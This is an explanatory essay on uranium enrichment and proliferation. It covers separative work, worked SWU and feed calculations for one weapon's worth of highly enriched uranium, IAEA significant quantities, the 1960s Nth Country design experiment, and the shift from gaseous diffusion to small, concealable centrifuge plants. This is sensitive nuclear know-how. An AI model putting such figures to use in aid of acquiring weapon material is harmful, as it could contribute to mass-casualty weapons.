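# How new enrichment technology made a first nuclear weapon cheaper to reach, and the parallel with AI efficiency

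## How uranium is enriched and how the effort is measured

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 (U-235) in uranium. Most nuclear power reactors run on slightly enriched uranium, and highly enriched uranium can be the explosive material in a nuclear weapon. The other established weapon material is plutonium, which reactors produce.

The claim at issue is that since 1945 the amount of enriched uranium in a first, simple weapon has changed little, while the plant that makes it has become far smaller and cheaper. Similarly, in artificial intelligence, the computing needed for a model of a given ability falls as methods improve. How alike the two cases are depends on what became cheaper in the nuclear one, and "cheaper" can mean several things.

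Krass (1983), in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, wrote that gaseous diffusion was the only practical enrichment method after the Second World War, and that most observers thought only the wealthiest industrial countries could afford it. Two decades of new techniques had since opened enrichment to "smaller, poorer and less technically advanced countries". Krass did not conclude that enrichment had become easy. The most dangerous process would be cheap, simple and compact at once, but none existed. Krass saw almost no chance of anyone ever finding one, because U-235 is so scarce in natural uranium and so nearly identical to U-238.

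### Isotopes, low enrichment and high enrichment

Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Every uranium atom has 92 protons; U-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 (U-238) has 146. Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235 and 99.3% U-238. Chemical behaviour depends almost entirely on the number of protons, so the ordinary chemistry used to purify metals leaves the two isotopes mixed. An enrichment process has to exploit another difference, usually mass, and the masses differ by little more than 1%.

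U-235 is scarce today partly because it decays faster than U-238. Krass calculated that uranium on the newly formed Earth must have contained almost 30% U-235. About 1.7 billion years ago the share was still slightly above 3%, close to that of modern reactor fuel, and a seam of ore in what is now Gabon became a natural nuclear reactor.

A nuclear explosion needs a fast chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others before the material blows itself apart. U-235 can sustain such a reaction but U-238 cannot, and natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235, so no quantity of natural uranium will explode. A reactor can run on natural uranium because it uses slowed neutrons and does not need a fast reaction. Krass put the limit for an explosion in uranium metal at roughly 10% U-235. The critical mass, the smallest amount that keeps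 a chain reaction going, is effectively infinite below that limit and drops steeply above it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, defines low-enriched uranium (LEU) in its 2022 safeguards glossary as uranium with less than 20% U-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) as uranium with 20% or more. It classes HEU as "direct use material", meaning that a state could make an explosive device from it without enriching it further. The 20% threshold is a convention that includes a safety margin. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives the usual levels as under 5% for power reactors, 20% for some research reactors and about 90% for weapons.

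Making this material is the hardest step towards a weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), at least for a country that has no enrichment plant yet. Before the air strikes of June 2025, Iran had large plants and a stock of partly enriched uranium, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought it would need "probably less than one week" to produce the HEU for one weapon. For the remaining work on the device itself, the Congressional Research Service reports estimates of about a year, from a State Department official in 2022, and of "several months", from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2023. Enrichment was by then the shorter step because Iran had already done the hard part, which was two decades of building.

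### Separation factor and cascade

Enrichment units rely on very different physics, but all of them split one stream of uranium, the feed, into two. The product stream is a little richer in U-235 than the feed, and the waste stream, called tails, is a little poorer. The separation factor measures how much one pass achieves. It is the ratio of U-235 to U-238 in the product divided by the same ratio in the tails. A factor of 1 means no separation, and many processes barely exceed 1 because the isotopes are so similar.

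One pass therefore enriches the uranium very little, so operators connect units in a cascade, in which each stage enriches the output of the stage before. The gains multiply, which is necessary because going from natural uranium to 90% raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 more than a thousandfold, from about 1:140 to 9:1. Connecting units in series raises the enrichment, and adding units in parallel increases the quantity produced. The number of units needed in series depends on the separation factor. In one chemical process that Krass described, several thousand units in series would reach only 3%, while a laser process might reach that level in a single unit.

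The separation factor also determines much of a plant's cost. When it is small, far more material has to circulate for the same output, so the plant needs very many units or very large ones, more floor space, and more uranium inside the equipment. A very large plant is also hard to hide. The operator waits longer for the first useful product too, because a cascade has to fill and settle before it delivers uranium at the intended enrichment. Krass gave the settling time as almost zero for laser processes, weeks or months for plants with small separation factors and large inventories, and 30 to 40 years for one chemical method at 90% enrichment.

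### Separative work

Comparing two plants needs a common measure, and neither tonnage nor final enrichment will do. One plant may enrich a great deal of uranium slightly while another enriches a small amount a long way. The physicist Paul Dirac dealt with this in 1941. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains, Dirac assigned each quantity of uranium a "value" that depends on its isotopic mix, and measured the performance of a separating device by the net value it adds. The result is separative work, and its unit is the separative work unit (SWU), which Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) defines as the standard measure of the effort that separating uranium isotopes requires. The formula is:

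ΔU = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF)

where

V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln[x/(1 − x)]

Here ΔU is the separative work in SWU. F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste, in kilograms. xF, xP and xW are the fractions of U-235 in those three streams, V is Dirac's value function, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because no uranium is lost in the process, F = P + W for uranium as a whole, and F·xF = P·xP + W·xW for U-235. Given P and the three fractions, we can calculate F, W and ΔU.

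The "value" V measures how thoroughly the two isotopes are separated and is unrelated to the uranium's price. It is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. A kilogram of natural uranium, which is nearly all U-238, therefore has a higher V than a kilogram enriched to 90% U-235.

The IAEA's benchmark for one weapon is 25 kg of U-235 contained in HEU, which is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. Suppose that the plant starts from natural uranium, which is 0.711% U-235, and leaves waste that is 0.3% U-235.

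| Stream | Mass of uranium (kg) | Fraction of U-235 | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (P) | 27.8 | 0.90 | 1.758 | 49 |
| Waste (W) | 6,035 | 0.003 | 5.771 | 34,828 |
| Feed (F) | 6,062 | 0.00711 | 4.869 | 29,517 |

Adding the first two rows and subtracting the third gives 5,360, so enriching about six tonnes of natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU. Nearly all of the added value is in the waste, because the plant has processed all of that metal and removed more than half of its U-235.

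The total effort depends on the fraction of uranium-235 left in the waste, which the operator chooses. If the operator lowers that fraction to 0.2%, the same product takes only 4.9 tonnes of natural uranium but about 6,300 SWU. A commercial operator chooses the fraction based on the prices of uranium and enrichment. A state short of ore or enrichment capacity might choose quite differently.

Most of the work also comes early in the process. Of the same 5,400 SWU, about three-quarters goes into reaching 4%, the strength of ordinary reactor fuel, and more than nine-tenths into reaching 20%, the legal line between LEU and HEU. This is because the early stages process tonnes of uranium and the late ones only kilograms. The Congressional Research Service records particular concern about Iran's stocks at 20% and 60% because they need relatively little further work to become weapons-grade.

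Civil fuel takes much more separative work in total. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) calculates that an order for 20 tonnes of 3% fuel, with 0.2% left in the waste, takes about 88,000 SWU. (The formula gives about 86,000.) The order takes as much separative work as about fourteen weapon quantities with the same waste fraction.

Within one type of plant, twice the separative work takes roughly twice the electricity and twice the equipment, consistent with MIT's description of separative work as proportional to the energy and capital a job requires. The proportion differs between types of plant, sometimes by a very large factor, which is consistent with Wood and colleagues' statement that separative work is "not a measure of energy". MIT writes the total cost of an enrichment job as the number of SWU multiplied by the cost of one SWU, and only the cost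 per SWU depends on the process. The job in the example would have required the same 5,400 SWU in 1945. This makes the unit suitable for testing a claim about falling costs, since one can compare the cost of the same output under each technology.

### Four kinds of cost

A country seeking a weapon cannot count on buying enrichment at the commercial price, which is what power companies pay to large existing plants. Those plants do not sell weapons-grade uranium to newcomers. Citizendium's *Separative Work Units (SWUs)*, an encyclopedia article, gives an average price of about $107 per SWU for 2023. At that rate 5,400 SWU would come to less than $600,000, a nearly meaningless figure for such a country. A state starting from nothing has to build its own capacity, which imposes at least four kinds of burden that can change independently.

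Electricity is the easiest input to measure. According to Citizendium, gaseous diffusion uses 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, while the gas centrifuge uses 50. Producing the weapon quantity above would therefore take about 13 million kilowatt-hours by diffusion or about 270,000 by centrifuge.

By contrast, the owner spends most of the capital before the plant produces its first SWU. Engineers rate a plant in SWU per year, so a plant of 5,400 SWU a year would need about a year to produce the quantity in the example, and a plant half that size would need about two. The owner can therefore, to some extent, spend less money by waiting longer. A weapon programme can be tiny by commercial standards. Krass put the capacity of a plant that fuels several reactors at hundreds of thousands of SWU per year, and 5,400 is less than three per cent of that.

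Neither of these figures includes skilled people or the years they take to learn. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a background paper for the US Congress, lists scientific and technical personnel, and design and engineering knowledge, as hurdles separate from equipment and feed material. Unlike those, a country has to acquire this knowledge only once, and it keeps the knowledge even if its machines are dismantled. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Iran, which the 2015 nuclear agreement had kept at least a year away from having enough material for one weapon. State Department officials later said that a return to the same limits would leave Iran less than a year away, because its engineers had since gained experience with more sophisticated centrifuges.

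The last difficulty is the risk of being detected, which has no natural unit. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, controlling the spread of these weapons depended on how hard they are to manufacture and how easy the programmes are to detect. A government that expects sanctions or an air strike if others find its plant will give that risk great weight, even when the plant is affordable. The risk tends to rise with electricity use, since Wood and colleagues name low power use among the reasons a centrifuge plant is easy to hide. But a process can be efficient and inconspicuous and still be too difficult or expensive for most countries. When Krass rated ten enrichment methods on five physical properties that make misuse easier, a laser process got the worst possible mark on all five, but Krass added that its lasers might prove so complex and expensive that only the richest and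 most advanced countries could build them.

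## How much material a first weapon needs, and whether that amount has changed

Cheaper enrichment matters most if a first weapon still needs the same amount of uranium. If that amount kept rising, better plants would only keep pace, and if it kept falling, enrichment would be only part of the reason weapons became cheaper to reach. Since 1945, only the destructive effect of a first-generation weapon has really stayed constant. The common claim that the threshold has not changed confuses that effect with the amount of material in a weapon and the total work a country must do to get one that works.

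### What one weapon destroys

The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or 15 kilotons. An explosion of the same size, at the same height over a city today, would produce the same blast wave and flash of heat, and would expose the same area to a given pressure. The pressure needed to bring down a brick wall is also the same. The number of deaths could be much higher or lower, however, because cities have changed. Reinforced concrete withstands blast much better than the wooden houses of 1945 did, but a modern centre may hold far more people per square kilometre.

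A first weapon could be much less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb and still wreck the middle of a city. Blast energy spreads through a volume of air, so the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the energy released. A one-kiloton explosion has a fifteenth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, but its blast reaches about 40% as far. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Reactor-Grade & Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*, a text on the campaign group's website, puts the radius of destruction slightly lower, at roughly one-third. These figures imply that the smaller explosion would devastate between a ninth and a sixth of the area.

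### Critical mass and the designer's skill

Physics also determines the critical mass. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Each may split another nucleus, be absorbed without splitting one, or escape through the surface of the metal. The number of neutrons produced depends on the volume of the piece, while the number that escape depends on its surface area. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area only by four, so a larger ball loses a smaller share of its neutrons. At the critical mass, fission produces just enough neutrons to replace those lost.

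A thin sheet has more surface than a ball of the same weight, so a sheet needs more metal to reach critical mass. But for a given composition, shape and surroundings, the critical mass doesn't vary by country or decade.

The amount of material that goes into a weapon is less fixed. A bomb blows itself apart in a tiny fraction of a second, and the share of its material that splits in that time depends on the quality of its design. In 1945, the Nagasaki bomb used its material more efficiently than the Hiroshima bomb. States with long experience and advanced designs can get the same explosion from less material. In 1994 the US Department of Energy declassified a statement that 4 kg of plutonium is, hypothetically, enough for one explosive device. It issued no such statement about U-235 at the time.

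The amount has therefore gradually fallen, though mainly for countries that have built weapons before. It is harder to tell how far it has fallen for a country building its first weapon, and the best-known official figure is little help.

### The IAEA's 25 kilograms

The figure of 25 kg of U-235 comes from the inspection of civil nuclear plants. The IAEA's standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons calls for the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it gives no number. The agency has no weapon designers, so it based its figures on information that the nuclear-weapon states provided in the mid-1960s. Its first safeguards glossary, in 1980, gave 25 kg of U-235 for HEU and 75 kg of U-235 for LEU, and both figures are still in use. The figure for plutonium is 8 kg.

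The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device "cannot be excluded". The figure includes an allowance for material lost in conversion and manufacturing, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass. People often take it to be the amount in a typical bomb, or the least that a bomb could contain, but Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, rejects both readings. It helps inspectors decide how often to visit a plant and how closely to measure the material there.

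The arithmetic of measurement explains why the number matters so much to them. A plant that handles uranium as a gas or a powder can never account for every gram. Inspectors compare the operator's books with their own measurements, and there is nearly always some difference, even when nobody has taken anything. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity with 90% probability, while raising a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the smallest loss that meets both aims is:

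d = 1.645σ + 1.282σ ≈ 2.93σ

Here d is the loss in kilograms and σ is the standard deviation of the measured difference. The first term is the alarm level, which a plant with no loss would exceed only 5% of the time. The second is the margin needed to make an alarm 90% likely after a loss of d. For d to be 25 kg, σ can be no more than about 8.5 kg. If the agency halved the significant quantity, the same plant would have to reduce σ to about 4.3 kg. Large plants that handle material in bulk are difficult to safeguard even at the present figures.

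Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, argued that a nuclear explosive needs far less material than the IAEA's figures suggested. They wrote to the agency's director general, Hans Blix, in August 1994, and within a week the Wall Street Journal reported that the IAEA itself considered its plutonium threshold too high. Cochran and Paine published a report on the subject in 1995. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the international figure. Moore attributes the gap to different assumptions about the adversary.

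The wording of the definition supports the critics. If a state might be able to make a device from 15 kg, the possibility cannot be excluded at that amount, and 25 kg is too high. Moore accepts that there is arguably a "hole" in the system if a state can divert enough for a weapon while staying below the present values. The figures are also not fully consistent with each other. The significant quantity of natural uranium is ten tonnes, but the worked example in the previous section produced 25 kg of U-235 in HEU from about six tonnes.

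The 25 kg figure is meant for a state making its first device, which will lose some material along the way and has no experience to draw on, so its defenders do not have to show that it is the smallest amount that could work. Lowering the figures would also be expensive. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change would set off a political argument among the member states that fund it.

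More inspections of this kind may also not be the best use of the money. India, Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and South Africa all produced their weapon material at plants they had not declared to the IAEA, so a stricter threshold for declared material would not have exposed any of them. A state that diverts less than a significant quantity still runs a considerable risk of detection. At a plant where σ is 8.5 kg, the loss of 12.5 kg would set off the alarm about 43% of the time. Since 1993 the agency has also aimed to detect a state that collects one significant quantity by taking smaller amounts from several sites.

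This seems a reasonable case for leaving an inspection target alone, but it is a poor reason to believe that a weapon needs 25 kg. In 1990 Blix asked the nuclear-weapon states whether the definitions should change, and they did not reply. The figure has stayed the same largely because the governments best placed to correct it did not, and because correcting it would be expensive, so its age is not evidence that the amount a weapon physically needs has stayed the same.

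What counts as significant also depends on who holds the material. For a country with no weapons, 25 kg might be enough for a first one, but it would change very little for a country with hundreds of warheads. Diplomats have long discussed a treaty to ban the production of material for weapons, which would apply to nuclear-armed states as well as others. *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists the meaning of "significant quantity" among the questions negotiators would face, because some parties would keep large stocks outside inspection.

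### From a paper design to a working weapon

A country with enough uranium still has to turn it into a weapon, and analysts disagree about whether to count it as a nuclear power before it has tested or displayed one. *A Nuanced Approach to Nuclear Weapons Analysis* (2010), a reply to the political scientist Jacques Hymans, supports his conclusion that sorting states by whether they have a significant quantity has limits. In that debate, "significant quantity" usually means enough material for several bombs, which is more than the IAEA means by the term. The importance of the distinction between having the material and having a weapon depends on how hard the remaining work is. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory ran an experiment on one part of that work.

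American officials then worried about what they called the Nth country problem, the prospect that an unknown number of further countries would acquire the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California wanted to know what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could achieve using only unclassified information, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

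The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified government records, posted the available reports on the experiment in January 2025, including a newly released account of the briefings that followed it. The laboratory picked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use any open literature and get unclassified help with computing, but had to avoid secret information. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that an expert's facial expression would not give anything away.

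The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three, ending with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The physicists worked part-time and had spent only about three person-years on it when they finished their draft report in December 1966. They chose to design a plutonium weapon, partly because they found it the more interesting problem, and acknowledged that they could have completed a uranium design "much sooner". Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that a real government might care less about interesting physics and more about quick results. Three years is therefore probably an overestimate of the time a similar team would need to design a uranium weapon.

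The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Nobody built the device, but Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the summary report, told the physicists it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because the Department of Energy removed most of the technical content and the detailed conclusions before releasing the reports. Frank placed the three physicists in the top quartile of Americans with physics doctorates, and when someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not. A government that wants a bomb can presumably find three physicists that good, but getting the fissile material, which the design assumes it already has, is much harder.

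In the summary report's appendix on costs, C. R. Henry wrote that the major expense would be producing the plutonium. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, roughly $600 million in today's money, and would then take about $10 million a year and several hundred employees to run. Although three people could design the weapon, producing the material for it required an industrial operation. A uranium weapon would have required an enrichment plant instead of the reactor, and in the 1960s that meant gaseous diffusion.

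A design on paper also leaves out the experience of making things. Frank thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that real understanding was much harder to pass on, although many people after the war believed the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. The National Security Archive connects his remark with tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and from experienced colleagues and cannot fully write down. A new weapon state has to build up these skills in its own workshops. It also has to make every part to the required standard, get the parts to work together, and have some way of delivering the weapon. The Livermore design would have fitted in an aircraft or a lorry but was too big for a missile.

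All of this has become easier since 1945, and much of the change came early. The scientists at wartime Los Alamos included some of the world's best physicists, but they did not know whether a bomb was possible. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden knew that it was, and they had two decades of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Computing has become much cheaper since then. Recent American estimates for Iran, of several months to about a year, suggest that the remaining work is still considerable. But if three people could produce a credible design by 1967, later savings on design cannot have taken much off the total cost. The National Security Archive still considers access to the material the most significant barrier.

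A newcomer therefore needs less material than before and finds the rest of the task easier, so part of the fall in the cost of a first weapon is unrelated to enrichment. That part looks fairly small. If a first weapon needs only half of the IAEA's 25 kg, the separative work also falls by half, whereas centrifuges do the same work with about a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion uses. Even if Cochran and Paine were right and the requirement were much less than half the IAEA's figure, the switch to centrifuges would still have made the larger difference.

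## From gaseous diffusion to the gas centrifuge

### The wartime plants at Oak Ridge

The enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came from Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, built three enrichment plants there at the same time, because nobody knew which method would work on a large scale. Two of them, Y-12 and K-25, are the usual baseline for later comparisons.

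The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, separated uranium isotopes with machines called calutrons, which gave uranium atoms an electric charge and sent them through a strong magnetic field in a vacuum tank. The field bent the path of the lighter U-235 atoms more tightly, so they landed in a different container from the U-238. A calutron separates the isotopes well in one pass but handles very little material, so the project needed a great many calutrons and operators. Construction began in February 1943. At its peak the plant employed 22,000 people, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Oak Ridge*. Labour was short, so many of the operators were young women just out of high school, doing a job that only scientists had done at the original laboratory in Berkeley.

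K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, needed fewer people but a lot of money. President Roosevelt approved it in December 1942 at an estimated cost of $100 million. It eventually cost $500 million and employed 12,000 workers, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History puts the cost at $512 million, or $6.5 billion in 2010 dollars. In *Inside K-25*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) calls it the most expensive single part of the Manhattan Project, costing about a quarter more than the entire plutonium site at Hanford. Its 54 adjoining four-storey buildings formed a U almost half a mile long and covered nearly 2 million square feet (about 185,000 square metres).

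The builders started with the power station because generators took a long time to deliver and, if diffusion failed, the government could sell the station to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power company. It was the largest steam-electric station in the world at the time, but it supplied only part of the electricity K-25 needed. The Authority's coal and hydroelectric plants were one reason for choosing Tennessee, according to the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (2005). R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and one of Wood's co-authors, said in a 2025 lecture that K-25 used three times as much electricity as Detroit.

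Much of this money was spent on the plant before anyone could be sure it would work. The process depends on a barrier with microscopic pores, and nobody had made a suitable one when construction began in May 1943. The first stages were ready for testing in April 1944, still without a suitable barrier, and a full solution did not seem likely until late that year. K-25 began producing section by section from February 1945 and sent its partly enriched uranium to Y-12 for final enrichment.

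After the war, K-25 could produce more enriched uranium than Y-12 at a lower cost. Many of Y-12's calutrons had shut down by the end of 1946, and over 20,000 jobs were lost. The third plant, S-50, used liquid thermal diffusion. It had taken only 69 days to build, but it used too much power for what it produced, and it closed in the same year. The United States then used only gaseous diffusion to enrich uranium for the rest of the Cold War.

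### Why a diffusion plant is large

Gaseous diffusion requires a gaseous uranium compound, usually uranium hexafluoride, in which each uranium atom is bound to six fluorine atoms. Fluorine has only one stable isotope (World Nuclear University, 2025), so any difference in weight between two molecules of the gas comes from the uranium.

At a given temperature all the molecules have the same average energy, so the light ones move slightly faster than the heavy ones and hit the walls of their container more often. If a wall has small enough pores, slightly more of the light molecules escape through it. The speed of a molecule varies with the inverse square root of its mass, which limits what a single pass can achieve:

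α = √(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

Here α is the separation factor, and 352 and 349 are the molecular masses of the gas when the uranium is U-238 and U-235, respectively. The masses of the atoms set the limit, so better engineering can approach it but not raise it.

With a factor this close to 1, a plant needs thousands of stages. The factor α, 1.0043, compares a stage's product with its waste. The gain over the stage's own feed is only about half as large, so each stage multiplies the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by about 1.00215. In weapons-grade uranium that ratio is about 1,260 times the ratio in natural uranium. The number of stages, n, must therefore satisfy 1.00215ⁿ = 1,260, which gives more than 3,000. K-25 had 2,892 stages, and in 1945 it still relied on Y-12 for the final enrichment.

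The quantity of gas is an even bigger problem than the number of stages. Abajian and Fishman (1973), in *Supplying enriched uranium*, give this relation for a separating device:

separative work ∝ L × (α − 1)²

L is the flow of gas through the device. For diffusion, (α − 1)² is about 0.00002, so L has to be huge to produce a useful amount of separative work. The plant recirculates the same few tonnes of uranium many times, and each pass through a barrier barely changes its enrichment.

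The gas flows through a barrier only if the pressure on the far side is lower, so a compressor has to raise the pressure again before the next stage. Compression also heats the gas, and the plant has to remove that heat. The Paducah plant in Kentucky, which dates from 1954, covered 74 acres and circulated 500 million gallons of water a day. At full output it drew 2,550 megawatts, or about 8,500 watts per square metre of its area.

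By 1973 the three American diffusion plants together could produce 17.2 million SWU a year, and at full capacity they needed 6,000 megawatts, enough for the whole state of Minnesota. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that works out at:

6,000,000 kW × 8,760 h ÷ 17,200,000 SWU ≈ 3,060 kWh per SWU

Citizendium's range of 2,400 to 2,500 kWh per SWU is lower, and World Nuclear University gives a figure of up to 3,000. Improvements to the American plants probably explain much of the gap. Abajian and Fishman describe two upgrades, planned for the following years, that would raise capacity to about 27.7 million SWU with only another 1,330 megawatts of power. Consumption would then fall to about 2,300 kWh per SWU, so diffusion could still be improved in the 1970s, but not by much.

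Five states built large diffusion plants: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They are also the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. China's success shows that a poor country could build such a plant if its government was determined enough. In 1959 an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the American nuclear programme, thought China would not have diffusion technology "for many years to come". *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (National Security Archive, 2012) notes that he was mistaken. China tested a uranium bomb in 1964. Argentina later built a small diffusion plant and, according to Kemp's 2025 lecture, is the only country with enrichment capacity that does not rely on centrifuges.

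Even the nuclear powers' small diffusion plants were much larger than a first weapon required. The smallest in Abajian and Fishman's list, the French plant at Pierrelatte, had an estimated capacity of 200,000 SWU a year. At 5,400 SWU per weapon, as in the earlier example, that is enough for about 37 weapons a year. A cascade needs thousands of stages whether it produces a kilogram or a tonne, and every stage needs its own compressor, cooling and instruments. Making each stage smaller saves some money, but the cost falls much more slowly than the output, so a country that wanted one weapon a year had, in effect, to pay for the capacity to make dozens. Abajian and Fishman wrote that economical diffusion plants required investments of more than a billion dollars each.

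### How a centrifuge separates uranium

A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder containing uranium hexafluoride gas that spins very fast around its own axis. The rotation presses the gas against the wall, while the random motion of the molecules tends to spread them evenly. Heavy molecules concentrate slightly closer to the wall than light ones, so the gas nearer the centre has a slightly higher proportion of U-235.

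Separation in a centrifuge depends on the difference between the two molecular masses, whereas in diffusion it depends on their ratio. Uranium is hard to separate by diffusion because the two uranium hexafluoride molecules have nearly equal masses, 352 and 349. In a centrifuge, a difference of three units is just as useful in a heavy molecule as in a light one. Separation also increases steeply with rotor speed, so engineers can keep improving it by making the machine spin faster, which has no equivalent in diffusion.

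A circulating flow inside the cylinder then multiplies the effect. Gas moves one way along the wall and the other way nearer the centre, and the two streams exchange molecules along the whole length of the machine. Light molecules keep moving into one stream and heavy molecules into the other, so the difference builds up from end to end. Kemp compares this with distilling alcohol in a column, where vapour rises past liquid and becomes slightly stronger at each level. Enriched gas leaves the machine at one end and depleted gas at the other.

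Wood and colleagues put the typical separation factor of a centrifuge at 1.2 to 1.5. Because the gains multiply from stage to stage, this is a large improvement on gaseous diffusion's 1.004. Multiplying a ratio by 1.2 forty times raises it nearly 1,500-fold, while multiplying it by 1.0043 forty times raises it by less than a fifth. A centrifuge plant therefore produces weapons-grade uranium with tens of stages in series instead of thousands.

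The flow of gas falls by even more. With a separation factor of 1.2, (α − 1)² is 0.04, about 2,200 times the value for diffusion, so the centrifuge has to process roughly 2,200 times less gas for the same separative work. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the relation is accurate only for factors close to 1. The smaller flow explains most of the difference between the two kinds of plant. A centrifuge plant moves so little gas that it does not need halls of giant compressors or their cooling system.

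Centrifuges cut electricity use roughly fifty-fold, much less than the 2,200-fold cut in gas flow. For each kilogram of gas that passes through it, a centrifuge uses about forty times as much electricity as a diffusion stage, because it has to bring all the gas up to the speed of the rotor and keep the rotor turning day and night.

Wood and colleagues give a power density of 10,000 watts per square metre for diffusion plants, close to the 8,500 that follows from Paducah's power and area. A centrifuge plant uses about 160, they report, comparable to a building where people prepare and serve food. It can therefore occupy an ordinary industrial building.

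Kemp puts K-25's capacity at about 20 weapons a year and says that a modern centrifuge plant with the same capacity would take up about 25,000 square feet, the size of a high-school gymnasium. That is little more than one per cent of K-25's area. His figures agree fairly well with those of Wood and colleagues. Twenty weapons a year at 5,400 SWU each require 108,000 SWU a year. At 50 kWh per SWU, the plant would use an average of about 620 kilowatts, or about 265 watts per square metre of floor space.

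The centrifuge's drawback is that each machine handles so little gas that a commercial plant needs thousands of them in parallel, all spinning for years without breaking down. But the machines are small and identical, so a factory can mass-produce them, and the owner can start with a few and add more later. The owner of a diffusion plant can't start small in this way. A diffusion plant also fills slowly. Kemp says changing its enrichment level takes about a year, compared with about a day for centrifuges.

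### From Beams to Zippe

In 1919, Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston suggested using a centrifuge to separate isotopes. Researchers in the United States, Germany and Britain then tried for more than a decade without success, because currents in the gas kept remixing the isotopes. In 1934, Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia largely overcame this problem by running the rotor in a vacuum, which insulated it from surrounding heat, and he separated the isotopes of chlorine.

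The centrifuge was an early favourite, receiving nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion in 1941, according to Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012). The project tended to give each method to one leading scientist, and all of the centrifuge work took place in Beams's laboratory. Beams built a machine that could separate uranium, but it used a great deal of energy and broke down after short runs, and the Army dropped its support in January 1944, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The diffusion plant, K-25, still had no acceptable barrier at that point, but diffusion promised fewer mechanical problems, and its managers could solve the barrier problem while the plant was being built.

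Work continued in the Soviet Union, which had put captured German and Austrian specialists on the problem, but progress was slow. A returning prisoner later told the CIA that a German colleague had not expected anyone ever to use centrifuges on an industrial scale. In the early 1950s, though, a group that included the physicist Max Steenbeck and an Austrian prisoner of war, Gernot Zippe, produced a reliable machine that was much simpler than Beams's. They had changed how the rotor was supported, balanced and driven. Wellerstein calls the changes "clever, but hardly revolutionary".

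The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956. He briefed the AEC in Washington early the next year, and in 1958 the agency recruited him to repeat his Soviet work in a small laboratory at the University of Virginia, where Beams had long worked on the problem. He had done so by 1960. The AEC then paid Union Carbide, which ran the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, to develop a faster version and find out whether a set of machines would work together as a cascade. A Union Carbide study of February 1960 found no sign that anyone had managed to run even two centrifuges connected together.

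According to Kemp's account, which the National Security Archive quotes, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make all the centrifuge components themselves, then assembled a cascade and ran it at 80% efficiency, all within 15 months. K-25 had 12,000 workers, but it was a production plant, while the team built only a trial cascade. The team also had a proven design to start from and an employer with long experience of uranium hexafluoride. Its work is good evidence that a small group can master the centrifuge once somebody has shown how to do it, but much weaker evidence of how long a group would need without that help.

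In a 2012 article that Wellerstein discusses, Kemp goes further and argues that the centrifuge was already feasible during the Second World War. He points out that the solutions in Zippe's machine relied on engineering that mostly dated from around 1900, and that nothing about 1940s manufacturing ruled them out. In his view, Beams had a poor preliminary design and did not develop it far enough. If Kemp is right, the Manhattan Project spent half a billion dollars on K-25 because it lacked a few mechanical ideas.

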